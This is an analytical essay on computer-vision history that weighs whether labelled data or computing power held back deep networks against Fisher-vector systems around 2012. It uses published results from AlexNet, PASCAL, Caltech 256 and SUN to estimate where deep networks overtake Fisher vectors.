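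The 10.7-point figure overstates the network's lead over the best shallow encoding, because the two accuracies are different kinds of average. Sánchez and colleagues averaged accuracy over categories, so a rare category counted as much as a common one. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton averaged over images, which gives more weight to categories with many test images. Those categories also had more training images and so tended to be easier. Sánchez and colleagues learned of the difference by writing to the researchers who had trained the networks. As far as these papers show, nobody has published the network's average over categories, so the size of the correction is unknown. The 20-point lead in top-5 error on the same collection may need a similar correction.

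These results show that the encoding's capacity still mattered at 4.5 million images. An encoding of about 4,000 numbers reached 14.0%, compared with 21.9% for one of 65,000 numbers. A researcher who had tried only the short encoding would have seen little benefit from the large dataset and might have blamed the data. The results don't form a learning curve, since every method had roughly the same images.

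### Object detectors and a tenfold dataset

The same question arose in object detection, where a program must also draw a box around each object it finds. Many detectors of the time used HOG, or histograms of oriented gradients, a fixed description that records the strength of the edges in each direction for every small cell of the image. A template is a set of trained weights for these values. The program slides it over the image and looks for places where the weighted sum is high. Because a bus looks different from the front and from the side, a detector may have several templates and take the best score among them:

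score = maxₘ (wₘ · φ + bₘ),

where φ is the HOG description of one part of the image, wₘ is the set of weights for template m, and bₘ is a constant that adjusts that template's scores relative to the others.

Zhu, Vondrick and colleagues (2015), in *Do We Need More Training Data?*, built the PASCAL-10X dataset to see how far such detectors could improve. It covers 11 PASCAL categories and has 81,075 labelled objects, compared with 6,167 in the original. They copied PASCAL's procedure for finding photographs on Flickr and paid Mechanical Turk workers to draw the boxes. Together the workers got through about three images a second, so 10,000 images took less than an hour. It was evidently not very hard for a group to get ten times as many labels in a few categories.

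In the researchers' first experiments, adding examples sometimes made a detector worse. One cause was regularisation, a penalty on large weights that reduces overfitting. Training minimises the sum of this penalty and the errors on the examples, with a constant that sets the balance between them. The error total grows with the number of examples but the penalty does not, so if the constant stays fixed, adding examples weakens the protection against overfitting. When the researchers chose a new constant for each size of dataset, a face template improved with more faces. They note that most standard detectors kept the constant fixed, so other groups may have underestimated the value of data for the same reason.

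The other cause was the training penalty for errors, which grows without limit as a misclassified example's score gets worse. A few hard examples can therefore distort the whole template. A single template trained only on the frontal faces in the training set did better than one trained on the full set, which included faces from all angles. Even on the full training set, the frontal template made 470 errors, compared with about 900 for the other. Using several templates helps partly because unusual examples can go into their own templates, where they don't distort the others.

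When the constant was well chosen and each group of similar views had its own template, accuracy never fell as examples were added, but it soon levelled off. Zhu and colleagues found little improvement beyond about 100 examples per template and about 10 templates. In the 11 PASCAL categories, average precision rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of examples, so each additional point required multiplying the dataset by about the same factor. They extended the steepest line, for motorbikes, and estimated that reaching an average precision of 95% would require 10¹² examples.

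That number is best read as a measure of how slow progress was. It comes from extending a line based on fewer than 9,000 motorbikes by a factor of about 100 million, and the line must eventually flatten because no score can exceed 100%. Zhu and colleagues point out that 95% may be out of reach for any detector that uses HOG.

To find out whether HOG had already reached its limit, they tested part-based models that also used HOG. Such a model builds a template from smaller pieces, such as the eyes and mouth of a face, and lets them shift relative to one another. Every training image that contains a part helps to train that part, whatever the overall arrangement. The model can also recognise the roughly 10²⁰ arrangements that never occurred in training.

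| Detector, all using HOG | Buses | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rigid templates | 56% | 76% |
| Standard part-based model | 63% | 79% |
| Part-based model with hand-marked parts | not tested | 91% |

On buses, a version limited to the arrangements that occurred in training did slightly better still, with an average precision of 64%. On faces, the best model needed fewer than 200 examples, while the rigid templates had 900. Zhu and colleagues estimated by extrapolation that rigid templates would need 10¹⁰ faces to match it.

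The comparison on faces is less favourable to the model than it seems, because people had marked the positions of facial features in its training images. The model had fewer images but more information about each one. Without the marks, it improved on rigid templates by only 3 points. The gain on buses required no such labels, so it is better evidence that the rigid templates, rather than HOG, limited performance.

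Part-based models eventually levelled off too. In *Context Forest for efficient object detection with large mixture models*, Modolo, Vezhnevets and Ferrari (2015) combined six datasets to train detectors on up to 25,774 cars and 12,407 horses. A part-based model with four components, each for one view of the object, improved roughly with the logarithm of the number of images, then stopped improving. With all the car images, it did only 1% better than with a third of them. Adding components helped, up to 16 for cars and 10 for horses, but with 30 the model overfitted and did worse than with four.

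Modolo and colleagues also tested a detector that trains a separate template for every object in the training set, so its capacity grows with the data. It was still improving at the largest size, but its average precision was 52.7% on cars and 40% on horses, compared with 69.1% and 64.6% for the part-based model. Although this detector gained the most from more data, it was less accurate at every size they could test, so the method that improves fastest with more data is not necessarily the best choice. Neural networks could also have been less accurate than other methods on small datasets, even if they gained more from additional data.

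### Whether data, capacity or fixed features set the limit

The Fisher vector's basic features, its fixed descriptions of edges and colours, could also have been the main obstacle. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman tested this in *Deep Fisher Networks for Large-Scale Image Classification* by adding a layer while keeping those features and the contest's 1.2 million labels. Their system computes Fisher vectors for many small, overlapping regions of the image. It shortens them with weights learned from the labels, joins neighbouring ones, and computes a second Fisher vector from the results. The system can thus describe structures larger than a single patch, and the labels influence the description as well as the final classifier.

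The added layer raised top-5 accuracy from 76.4% to 79.2%. AlexNet reached 81.7% when it also classified only the original test image, without averaging its predictions over several crops, so the extra layer closed about half of the 5.3-point gap. That gap was smaller than the 8.7 points between AlexNet's published 83.0% and the 74.3% of Sánchez and Perronnin, partly because Simonyan and colleagues started with a better ordinary Fisher vector system.

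Some of the improvement may be due to length, since combining both layers increased the edge encoding from 82,000 to 213,000 numbers. The second layer's encoding alone, with 131,000 numbers, reached 77.7%. AlexNet also benefited from training on crops and mirror images, which Simonyan and colleagues did not use. The remaining 2.5 points therefore cannot confidently be attributed to the fixed edge and colour features.

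Perronnin and Larlus (2015), in *Fisher Vectors Meet Neural Networks*, kept the Fisher vector unchanged and replaced the linear classifier with several layers trained by backpropagation. This did significantly better than a standard Fisher vector system, so fixed features could evidently support higher accuracy than a linear classifier achieved with them.

Capacity was therefore the first limit on shallow systems, and the number of labels mattered more once an encoding was long enough to use them. In the Flickr experiments, going from 16 to 256 Gaussians added 11.2 points with 926,000 images. At 1.2 points per doubling of the number of images, the longer encoding would have needed about 600 times as many to gain another 11.2 points. For a group that already had a million labelled photographs in 2011, improving the encoding was a far more practical way to raise accuracy than adding labels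 of the same kind. The fixed features probably imposed a ceiling, but the gains from extra layers and movable parts suggest that most shallow systems had not reached it.

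## How deep networks do when labelled images are few

In 2013, convolutional networks did much worse than Fisher vectors when both had only a few thousand labelled images. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) trained a close relative of AlexNet on 30 photographs from each category of Caltech 256, about 7,700 in all. It classified 22.5% of the test images correctly, while a Fisher vector system reached 49.4% with the same number of training images. By 2021 a newer convolutional network, Inception-v4, had reached 67.2%, according to Papers With Code 2's *Image Classification on Caltech-256*, a community list of published results. That score comes from *Non-binary deep transfer learning for image classification* (2021), whose experiments also used 30 images per category. The network had no other training data. Much of the early networks' need for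 labels therefore came from weaknesses in the methods of the time.

### One network with and without ImageNet

Zeiler and Fergus started from AlexNet's design but gave the first layer smaller filters and placed them closer together. This cut a single network's top-5 error on ImageNet from 18.1% to 16.5%. Training their network on the ImageNet contest's images took about 12 days on one graphics card.

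They then applied the network to Caltech 256 in two ways. In one, they kept the first seven layers from ImageNet training and trained only a new final layer on the Caltech images. In the other, they trained the network from scratch, starting every layer at random values and using only the Caltech images. The difference between the two scores shows the combined contribution of the ImageNet labels and the computing time used to train on them. Because 243 Caltech images also appeared in ImageNet, they removed these from the ImageNet training set and retrained the network.

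The table sets their results beside the Fisher vector scores of Sánchez and colleagues.

| Images per category | Network from scratch | Fisher vector | Network pre-trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 9.0% | 41.0% | 65.7% |
| 30 | 22.5% | 49.4% | 70.6% |
| 60 | 38.8% | 57.3% | 74.2% |

Pre-training on ImageNet moved the same architecture from far behind the Fisher vector to far ahead of it. With 60 images per category, pre-training raised accuracy by 35 percentage points. With six images per category, the pre-trained network beat the best earlier result that Zeiler and Fergus cite, which used 60 per category.

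The network trained from scratch also gained more from additional images than the Fisher vector did. Going from 15 to 60 images per category raised the network's accuracy by 30 points and the Fisher vector's by 16, so the Fisher vector's lead fell from 32 points to 18.5. The network's error also fell by a larger proportion, 33% compared with 28%. These results are direct evidence that extra labels helped deep networks more than shallow encodings, at least on small collections.

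Pre-training gave the network a smaller lead over earlier methods on Caltech 101, an easier collection. With 30 images per category, the network scored 46.5% when trained from scratch and 86.5% after pre-training, compared with 84.3% for the best earlier method. Zeiler and Fergus questioned whether benchmarks with fewer than 10,000 training images were still useful.

The from-scratch scores probably understate what a network could have done in 2013. Zeiler and Fergus used a design meant for a million images, and a smaller network might have overfitted less. They found that removing two large layers, which held most of the parameters, raised the top-5 error on ImageNet only from 18.1% to 22.4%. They also report a training time of 17 minutes for Caltech 101. If that is for the network trained from scratch, longer training might also have helped.

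Another of their experiments shows that the network's upper layers benefited most from ImageNet. They cut the pre-trained network off after a given layer and trained a linear classifier on that layer's output, using 60 images per category from Caltech 256. Accuracy was 24.6% after the first layer, 51.3% after the fourth, 65.6% after the fifth and 71.7% after the seventh. Although the first four layers had been trained on over a million labelled images, classification from their output was less accurate than with the Fisher vector, which scored 57.3%. The upper layers provided the network's advantage, but they developed only after 40 to 50 passes through ImageNet, whereas the lower layers settled within a few.

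### Fisher vectors and networks under the same conditions

In *Return of the Devil in the Details*, Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues (2014) tested whether AlexNet's use of crops and mirror images explained part of its lead. They gave both kinds of system the same ten versions of every image (five crops and their mirror images) and the same type of linear classifier. The systems classified PASCAL's 2007 images, and the scores are mean average precision.

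| System | Numbers per image | Original images only | With crops and mirror images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vector, 256 clusters | 42,000 | 64.4% | 67.2% |
| Fisher vector, 512 clusters | 84,000 | 65.4% | 68.0% |
| Pre-trained network | 4,096 | 77.0% | 79.9% |
| Pre-trained network, short output | 128 | not reported | 78.6% |

Both methods gained about 3 points from the extra versions, so the difference between them stayed at about 12 points. If the Fisher vector had gained as much in the ImageNet contest, it would have closed about a third of AlexNet's 8.5-point lead on the 2010 data. That is a rough guess, because the two tests use different measures.

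Chatfield and colleagues first trained all their networks on the contest's 1.2 million labelled images, while the Fisher vector system had labels only for the PASCAL images. Most of the networks' 12-point lead could therefore have come from the extra labelled data. But the Xerox group's Fisher vector system had gained only about 7 points on PASCAL from a million loosely labelled Flickr photographs. A shallow system with extra labels would probably still have trailed the networks, although carefully checked labels might have helped it more.

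With only 128 numbers per image, the network still beat a Fisher vector of 84,000 numbers by more than 10 points, so its advantage did not come from a longer description either. Fisher vectors have to be long partly because their designers cannot know in advance which features will distinguish the categories. The network had learned which features matter from ImageNet, and this knowledge was also useful on PASCAL. Training the whole network further on the 5,000 PASCAL images, known as fine-tuning, brought the best score to 82.4%.

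In *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (2014), Agrawal, Girshick and Malik held the labels fixed and varied the amount of pre-training. They saved copies of an AlexNet-style network at several points during its training on ImageNet, then measured how well each copy described the PASCAL images.

| Training steps on ImageNet | Approximate passes | Score on PASCAL |
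|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 30.9% |
| 15,000 | 3 | 61.3% |
| 50,000 | 10 | 65.9% |
| 105,000 | 21 | 71.8% |
| 305,000 | 61 | 74.3% |

With all the labels available, the network had about matched one good shallow system on PASCAL after three passes, using about 5% of the computation of the full run. Sánchez and colleagues report 61.8% for that system, a Fisher vector using edges only. Beating the best Fisher vector of Chatfield and colleagues, at 68.0%, took roughly a third of the full run.

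### Training from scratch with tens of thousands of labels

Agrawal and colleagues, including the former sceptic Jitendra Malik, also trained the network from scratch on larger collections than Caltech 256. Their object detector, R-CNN, picks out regions of a photograph that may contain an object, then uses the network to classify each region. For classification, they trained it on half of the 108,000 SUN scene images. The detection scores in the table are mean average precision, and the SUN scores are accuracy averaged over categories.

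| Training data | From scratch | Pre-trained and fine-tuned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL detection, 13,000 boxes | 40.7% | 54.1% | 13.4 points |
| PASCAL detection, 37,000 boxes | 52.3% | 59.2% | 6.9 points |
| SUN scenes, about 54,000 images | 35.7% | 52.2% | 16.5 points |

In detection, 24,000 more boxes improved the network trained from scratch by 11.6 points, nearly as much as pre-training on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs did. A box gives an object's position as well as its category, and these boxes came from the task the detector had to perform. They were also not especially hard to get, as Zhu and colleagues found with PASCAL-10X. A detection group in 2012 could perhaps have done without ImageNet by collecting a modest number of additional boxes.

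Results also depended on how researchers used the network. An earlier detector, DetectorNet, had the same network architecture as R-CNN and also learned from PASCAL images alone. It scored 30.5%, even though it had more training images than the version of R-CNN that scored 40.7%. A poor result from a network trained from scratch can therefore reflect the system around the network more than a lack of labels.

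The network compares much less favourably on SUN. It scored 35.7% with an average of about 136 training images per category, whereas the Fisher vector of Sánchez and colleagues scored 47.2% with only 50. Agrawal and colleagues used their own division into training and test images, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but that difference is unlikely to explain an 11.5-point gap in favour of the system with fewer images. A Fisher vector trained on as many images as the network might have matched or beaten even the pre-trained network's 52.2%. Fisher vectors summarise patches from the whole photograph, which may make them better suited to scenes than to single objects.

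### Learning curves on parts of ImageNet

Caltech, PASCAL and SUN differ from ImageNet in more than size. Training on random subsets of ImageNet changes the number of training images but keeps the categories and test images the same. *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet* (2016) reports this experiment with a version of AlexNet, using photographs shrunk to 128 pixels to save computing time.

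| Training images | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| 200,000 | 30.5% |
| 400,000 | 39.3% |
| 600,000 | 42.5% |
| 800,000 | 43.8% |
| 1,200,000 | 47.1% |

The first doubling added 8.8 points, and further images added about 5 points per doubling. The curve had not levelled off at 1.2 million images, so this network still had too few labels even with the whole contest dataset.

The researchers also replaced some of the labels with wrong ones chosen at random. With 32% of the labels wrong, accuracy fell to 40.1%, about the same as when the network was trained on only 400,000 correctly labelled images, roughly a third of the full set. The laborious checking of ImageNet's labels therefore helped as much as adding a great many images would have. Real mistakes may do less harm than random ones, though, since a person who mislabels a photograph usually picks the label of something similar.

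Much smaller subsets appear in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. Its experiments used residual networks, a deeper type that came after AlexNet, with between 1 and 800 images per ImageNet category. The researchers searched for the best network size for each amount of data. Above a certain point, the error followed a power law,

error = α × D⁻ᵇ,

where D is the number of training images, α is a constant and b was 0.309 for the top-1 error and 0.488 for the top-5 error. Doubling the images therefore cut the top-1 error by about 19% and the top-5 error by about 29%. Most later studies of image recognition have also found power laws, according to *A Probabilistic Method to Predict Classifier Accuracy on Larger Datasets* (2023).

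Below about 25 images per category, or 25,000 in total, the residual networks did hardly better than random guessing, but a Fisher vector scored 21.1% on SUN's 397 categories with five images per category. The residual networks' results in this "small data region" probably make deep networks look weaker than they are. The researchers had removed a common protection against overfitting, and they warn that poor training settings can leave a network no better than guessing even when it has enough data. Zeiler and Fergus's network scored 9.0% on Caltech 256 with 15 images per category, where guessing would give 0.4%.

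The best network size also grew with the dataset, but more slowly. With ten times as many images, the best network had about 3.7 times as many parameters. The best network for a tenth of ImageNet would therefore have been smaller than AlexNet, which is another reason not to treat AlexNet's results on small collections as the best that deep learning could do.

A network could get much of the benefit of pre-training from only part of ImageNet. Huh, Agrawal and Efros pre-trained AlexNet on different numbers of images per category and fine-tuned it for PASCAL detection (*What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, 2016). The network scored 41.3% with no pre-training and 58.3% after pre-training on the full 1,000 images per category. Pre-training on 125 images per category gave half of that improvement (49.8%), and 500 images gave more than 90% of it (57.0%).

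The labels didn't have to be very detailed, either. When Huh and colleagues kept all the images but merged the 1,000 categories into 127 broad ones, grouping breeds of dog together, for example, the score fell only to 55.5%. They also left out every category that overlapped with PASCAL's, and the network still reached 57.8%. ImageNet evidently helped with other tasks because the network learned general visual features from it, which it could have learned from fewer and simpler labels. Accuracy on ImageNet itself fell more steeply as Huh and colleagues removed images.

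### Where the network overtakes the Fisher vector

None of these experiments trained a Fisher vector and a network on the same ImageNet subsets, so estimating the crossover, the number of labels at which a 2012-style network becomes more accurate than a Fisher vector, requires some extrapolation. The network was less accurate with 15,000 images on Caltech 256 and 54,000 on SUN, and more accurate with 1.2 million on ImageNet. At least four methods can narrow this range.

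On Caltech 256, the Fisher vector's lead over the network shrank by 5.1 points when the number of images per category doubled from 15 to 30, and by 8.4 points when it doubled again to 60. If each further doubling cut the remaining 18.5-point lead by between 5.1 and 8.4 points, the network would catch up at 280 to 740 images per category, or about 70,000 to 190,000 images in all.

The ImageNet subsets suggest a higher number. With all the images, AlexNet led the best Fisher vector by 8.5 points. If AlexNet lost as many points on smaller subsets as the 128-pixel network did, and the Fisher vector lost between 1 and 4 points each time the dataset was halved, the two systems would be level at 150,000 to 330,000 images. The 1-point rate resembles the Fisher vector's slow progress on large numbers of Flickr images, and the 4-point rate allows for ImageNet's better labels. This calculation mixes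 a lead in top-5 accuracy with losses in top-1 accuracy.

The power law avoids that problem because it has a separate exponent for the top-5 error. AlexNet's top-5 error on the 2010 contest data was 17.0%, and the Fisher vector's was 25.5%. With D images, the estimates become

AlexNet: 17.0 × (1,200,000 / D)^0.488

Fisher vector: 25.5 + f × log₂(1,200,000 / D),

where f is the number of points that the Fisher vector loses per halving. If f is 4, both errors are about 33.5% at 300,000 images. If f is 1, they meet at about 470,000. The exponent comes from a different type of network, however, and AlexNet's own curve may have been less steep.

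The crossover appears to come even later on SUN. Extending the Fisher vector's curve to 136 images per category would give it about 58%, about 22 points above the network trained from scratch. At the rates seen on Caltech 256, the network would need between 340,000 and 1.1 million images to match the Fisher vector.

| Evidence | Estimated crossover |
|---|---|
| Caltech 256, extended upwards | 70,000 to 190,000 |
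| ImageNet subsets | 150,000 to 330,000 |
| Power law for top-5 error | 300,000 to 470,000 |
| SUN scenes, extended upwards | 340,000 to 1.1 million |

For photographs of objects, a reasonable estimate is that deep networks overtake the Fisher vector at a few hundred thousand labelled images, though the crossover could well be anywhere from 100,000 to 500,000. The weakest assumption is how quickly the Fisher vector's performance falls as the number of images shrinks. If it lost 7 or 8 points on ImageNet each time the number of images was halved, as it did on small collections, AlexNet would still have been ahead at 200,000 images and the crossover would be much lower. A smaller or better-tuned network would also have lowered it.

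With a tenth of the ImageNet contest's labels, or about 120,000, AlexNet's lead over the Fisher vector would probably have disappeared. The collections available before ImageNet held between 9,000 and 131,000 images, and a network like AlexNet would probably have lost to the Fisher vector on most of them. Vision researchers therefore had a good reason to prefer hand-designed features, apart from any prejudice against neural networks.

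### What can replace labels

Crops and mirror images were the easiest substitute for more labelled photographs in 2012, since they require only more computation. Chatfield and colleagues gained 3 points for the Fisher vector this way. At 1.2 points per doubling of the number of images, the rate for the long encoding on Flickr, the same gain would have required nearly six times as many labelled images. But a cropped photograph of a cat shows the same cat in the same pose, and ten versions per image came nowhere near closing the gap with the pre-trained networks.

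Longer training is another way to use more computation. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (Emam, Kondrich and colleagues, 2021) reviews experiments by Kaiming He, Ross Girshick and Piotr Dollár on COCO, a large collection for object detection. When trained until it stopped improving, a detector that started from random values matched one pre-trained on ImageNet, so pre-training mainly saved time. But with less than 10% of COCO, the detector trained from scratch did significantly worse, no matter how long it trained.

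Only the cost kept researchers from training for longer in 2012, but the COCO result would not have helped a group with few labels. The detector could do without ImageNet's labels because it had plenty of COCO's. Pre-training also mattered less in the PASCAL results once there were more boxes.

In a few narrow tasks, even small collections of labelled images were enough. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* reports that on two small datasets of closely related categories, fine-tuning a network pretrained on ImageNet gave little benefit over training from scratch. Datasets of this kind include Stanford Cars, with 8,144 training images of 196 models of car, and FGVC Aircraft, with 6,667 images of 100 types of aircraft. Pictures of cars vary less than pictures of objects in general, and general features learned from ImageNet may help little in telling one model of car from another.

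Unlabelled photographs were plentiful in 2012, and researchers already knew ways to learn from them. One was sparse coding, in which a program learns a set of small patterns from image patches, without labels, and describes each patch as a combination of a few of them. Liefeng Bo and others stacked several layers of sparse coding and reached 55.2% on Caltech 256 with 60 labelled images per category. That was over 16 points better than Zeiler and Fergus's network trained from scratch, and close to the Fisher vector's 57.3%. In 2013, then, a system with several layers could compete on a small collection if it learned its features without labels, but it had no advantage over the best shallow encoding.

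Later methods trained the network on tasks whose answers come from the photograph itself, such as predicting the colours of a grey image or the relative position of two patches. This is self-supervised learning, and it requires computation and new ideas as well as images. In 2016 Huh and colleagues reported that such methods often came close to supervised ImageNet pre-training on other tasks, but that none had beaten it. Five years later, Emam and colleagues wrote that self-supervision could dramatically reduce the number of labels needed, though they still considered human labels indispensable. Most of them worked at Scale AI, which sells data labelling, so they had an interest in that conclusion. The more successful self-supervised methods were not yet available in 2012.

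Computer-generated images come with labels, because the program that draws a car already has the car's location in its data. Emam and colleagues describe an experiment on street scenes in which a system had to assign every pixel to a category. Training on images from a video game and a third of the real photographs gave better results than training on all the real photographs. Without any real photographs, accuracy was more than 20 points lower. Video games existed well before 2012, so this method was unavailable partly because nobody had yet developed the idea. Drawing the thousands of categories in ImageNet would have been far harder than drawing streets.

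A larger network can get more out of the same labels, but only up to a point. In the experiments with 128-pixel images, doubling the number of filters and units in each layer raised top-1 accuracy from 47.1% to 53.3%, a bigger gain than going from 600,000 images to 1.2 million. Making the layers four times as wide raised accuracy to 56.3%, and widening them further added almost nothing. Zeiler and Fergus saw why when they enlarged nearly all the layers of their own network. Its top-1 error on the training images fell from 33.1% to 10.0%, but its error on new images only fell from 38.4% to 38.3%. The extra capacity had gone almost entirely into memorising the training set, so more computation alone could not make up for the missing labels.

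Better methods did far more, raising the 128-pixel network's accuracy from 47.1% to 53.0%, again more than the gain from doubling the number of images. The researchers combined several refinements, including a smoother schedule for reducing the size of the training adjustments and a different way of summarising each layer's output. They reported that these required no more computation. Some were simple enough for anyone to have tried in 2012. The smoother schedule alone added 2.2 percentage points.

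The clearest case is Inception-v4, which scored 45 points higher on Caltech 256 than Zeiler and Fergus's network and 18 points higher than the Fisher vector, with 30 images per category and no pre-training. Computing power probably explains little of this. The training set was about 170 times smaller than the contest's, so even a network that performed 100 times as many operations per image as AlexNet would have needed less computation than AlexNet did in the contest, for the same number of passes. A group in 2012 could probably have trained such a network on Caltech 256, but nobody knew how to design it. Labels still helped, since pre-training raised Inception-v4's accuracy to 85.9%.

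Even so, without ImageNet, deep learning might not have overtaken the Fisher vector when it did. Researchers developed the newer architectures largely by checking which designs did best on ImageNet. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* reports that those designs were also more accurate on the two small datasets where pre-training barely helped. ImageNet's labels may therefore have improved the accuracy of even a network never trained on ImageNet, because its designers used those labels to choose the architecture.

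## Whether computing power was the scarce input in 2012

Training AlexNet took roughly 5 to 50 times as many arithmetic operations as training the best Fisher vector system on the same images, so faster hardware could in principle explain AlexNet's lead. If hardware were the whole explanation, shallow systems would improve a great deal when given more computation. The published results suggest that they improved only a little unless their designers also changed the method.

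### How much computation each system used

The Fisher vector researchers reported processor time, so any count of operations is an estimate. The 2010 contest slides by Sánchez and colleagues list 1,140 processor-hours for one feature type, edges, on the contest's training images. Extracting the patches took 36 of those hours, preparing the compression took 48, computing and compressing the Fisher vectors took 96, and training the linear classifiers took the other 960. With 16 processors in parallel, the whole job took about four days.

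A processor of that period might have performed 1 to 10 billion useful operations per second on this kind of work. Over 1,140 hours (4.1 million seconds), the total would be between 4 × 10¹⁵ and 4 × 10¹⁶ operations. AlexNet's 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations is between 11 and 115 times as many.

A run from the following year gives a rough check on the assumed speed. Sánchez and Perronnin trained 1,000 classifiers on vectors of 262,144 numbers in about five and a half hours, again on 16 processors. Training each classifier took 50 passes through about 2,500 images, half of them from its own category. At four operations per number, two to compute the score and two to adjust the weights, the total is about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ operations, which works out to only 0.4 billion per processor per second. This count leaves out the work of unpacking the compressed vectors, but the low speed suggests that the true totals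 for shallow systems are near the bottom of the range or below it.

The table uses the same assumption for three systems trained on the 2010 contest data. For the first, it also uses the assumption that colour features took as long to compute as edge features.

| System | Processor-hours | Estimated operations (units of 10¹⁶) | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vector, 2010, edges and colour | 2,280 | 0.8 to 8 | 66.4% |
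| Fisher vector, 2011, edges and colour | 2,690 | 1 to 10 | 74.3% |
| Deep Fisher network, 2013, edges only | 4,800 | 2 to 17 | 73.7% |
| AlexNet | graphics cards | 47 | 83.0% |

Other entrants in the 2010 contest probably used a similar amount of computation to the Xerox group. ImageNet's organisers plotted the entrants' training times on a scale that ended at 3,500 processor-hours, which would be about 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ operations.

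### What more computation did for shallow systems

Much of the Xerox group's processor time in 2010 added almost no accuracy. Classifier training took 960 hours for 500 rounds, but according to the slides, 50 rounds would have done nearly as well. Stopping there would have cut the total from 1,140 hours to 276. In their 2011 experiments, Sánchez and Perronnin found that ten times as many rounds added only 1 to 2 percentage points. Computation helped much more when it was used for extra patches and longer encodings, so how a group used its processor time mattered more than how much it used.

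The experiments on 10,184 categories show this even more clearly. Deng, Berg and colleagues (2010) reported in *What does classifying more than 10,000 image categories tell us?* that computational issues become crucial in designing algorithms at that scale. Their bag-of-visual-words system needed about six years of processor time to train its classifiers and reached a top-1 accuracy of 6.4%. On the same assumption as before, that training took between 2 × 10¹⁷ and 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, a range that includes AlexNet's total for the smaller contest dataset. The Xerox group's Fisher vector system reached 16.7%, and its classifiers took 70 days of processor time to train, about a thirtieth as much. It used a richer description of the image and a simpler classifier than Deng and colleagues' system, in which the computation had gone into the more complicated classifier.

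Adding a second layer to the shallow pipeline was a better use of extra computation. Simonyan and colleagues trained the deep Fisher network, a two-layer Fisher vector system, on edge features in about a day on a cluster of 200 processor cores, without graphics processors. This took about 3.6 times as much processor time as the 2011 Fisher vector system needed for one feature type. The second layer raised top-5 accuracy from 68.5% to 73.7% with edge features alone, and the network reached 79.2% when colour features were added.

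Simonyan and colleagues also trained their own copy of AlexNet, which scored 83.2%, and multiplied its probabilities by those of the deep Fisher network. The combination scored 85.6%, so the two systems must have made partly different mistakes. A well-equipped university group could have run 200 cores for a day, and could probably have built the deep Fisher network for the 2012 contest if anyone had worked out the design. The shallow pipeline mainly lacked a good way to use more computation.

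### Why AlexNet needed graphics processors

Training AlexNet took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations over five to six days, or about 500 billion per second on each of its two graphics cards. The Xerox group's server had 16 processors, each performing 1 to 10 billion operations per second, so it would have needed between one and eleven months for the same training, even if the work had divided perfectly among them. A group might tolerate that for a single run, but designing a network takes many runs.

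Memory was also a limit, since AlexNet was too big for one card. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton compare it with a one-card version with half as many filters in most of its convolutional layers. The larger network's top-5 error was 1.2 points lower and its top-1 error 1.7 points lower. The comparison slightly favours the smaller network, which kept its last convolutional layer at full size. But AlexNet beat the 2011 Fisher vector system by 8.7 points on the 2010 data, so a network that fitted on one card would almost certainly have won too.

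Some of the speed came from a better method. Units in older networks responded along an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends, which slows training. AlexNet's units output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. In a test on small photographs, a four-layer network with these units reached a given training error six times faster than one with the older kind. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton say that they could not have experimented with such large networks using the older units. Dropout, which they used to make up for a shortage of labels, roughly doubled the number of training steps and so accounted for about half of their computation.

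Yet the Toronto group also had more labelled images than it could easily use. The whole of ImageNet held 15 million, and 90 passes through them would have taken the group's two graphics cards more than two months. *Fast Convolutional Nets With fbfft* (2014), which describes faster software for convolutional networks, also names the amount of computation required as one factor that had, until shortly before, limited their use on large datasets. In 2012 the group could download extra labelled images for free, but training on them took so long that computing power was the tighter constraint.

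### Networks on graphics processors without ImageNet

Researchers in Lugano, Switzerland, had already trained neural networks on graphics processors, using older, smaller collections of images. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) trained networks without convolutional layers on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits. Their graphics card ran the training calculations about 40 times faster than an ordinary processor, so the last column of the table multiplies their training times by 40 to estimate how long an ordinary processor would have taken.

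| Parameters | Error | Time on a graphics card | Approximate time on a processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 0.49% | 23 hours | 39 days |
| 3.3 million | 0.46% | 44 hours | 74 days |
| 6.7 million | 0.41% | 67 hours | 111 days |
| 12.1 million | 0.35% | 115 hours | 191 days |

The best earlier result was 0.39%, from a more complex method. Computing power was the scarce input here. The digits had been available for over a decade, the training algorithm was older still, and accuracy improved as the networks grew. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software".

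Digits are an unusually favourable case, however, because a computer can generate new examples of them. The program stretched, rotated and distorted every digit before each pass, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. A slightly distorted 7 is still a plausible 7, and much of the variation in real handwriting consists of similar distortions. Photographs of objects vary in many more ways than handwritten digits do.

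Results on CIFAR-10, a collection with 50,000 training photographs in 10 categories, show the difference. The photographs are only 32 pixels on a side. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011), in *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, varied both the size of a convolutional network and its training images:

| Filters per layer | Shifted copies of images | Error | Time per pass |
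|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | no | 28.9% | 93 seconds |
| 100 | yes | 20.3% | 111 seconds |
| 200 | yes | 19.9% | 248 seconds |
| 300 | yes | 19.5% | 532 seconds |
| 400 | yes | 19.5% | 875 seconds |

Shifting the images by up to 5% removed 8.6 points of error and took a fifth more time. Making the network four times as wide removed less than one point and took nearly eight times as long. The network evidently lacked varied examples, and a faster processor would have helped little. It narrowly beat the best earlier result, an error rate of 20.4%.

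The same paper describes a similar shortage in NORB, a collection of photographs of toys. NORB has many thousands of images, but its training set shows only five toys per category. The networks learned these within a few passes and then did poorly on new toys. Cireşan and colleagues called convolutional networks the best image recognisers that learn from examples, "provided there is a labeled dataset of sufficient size".

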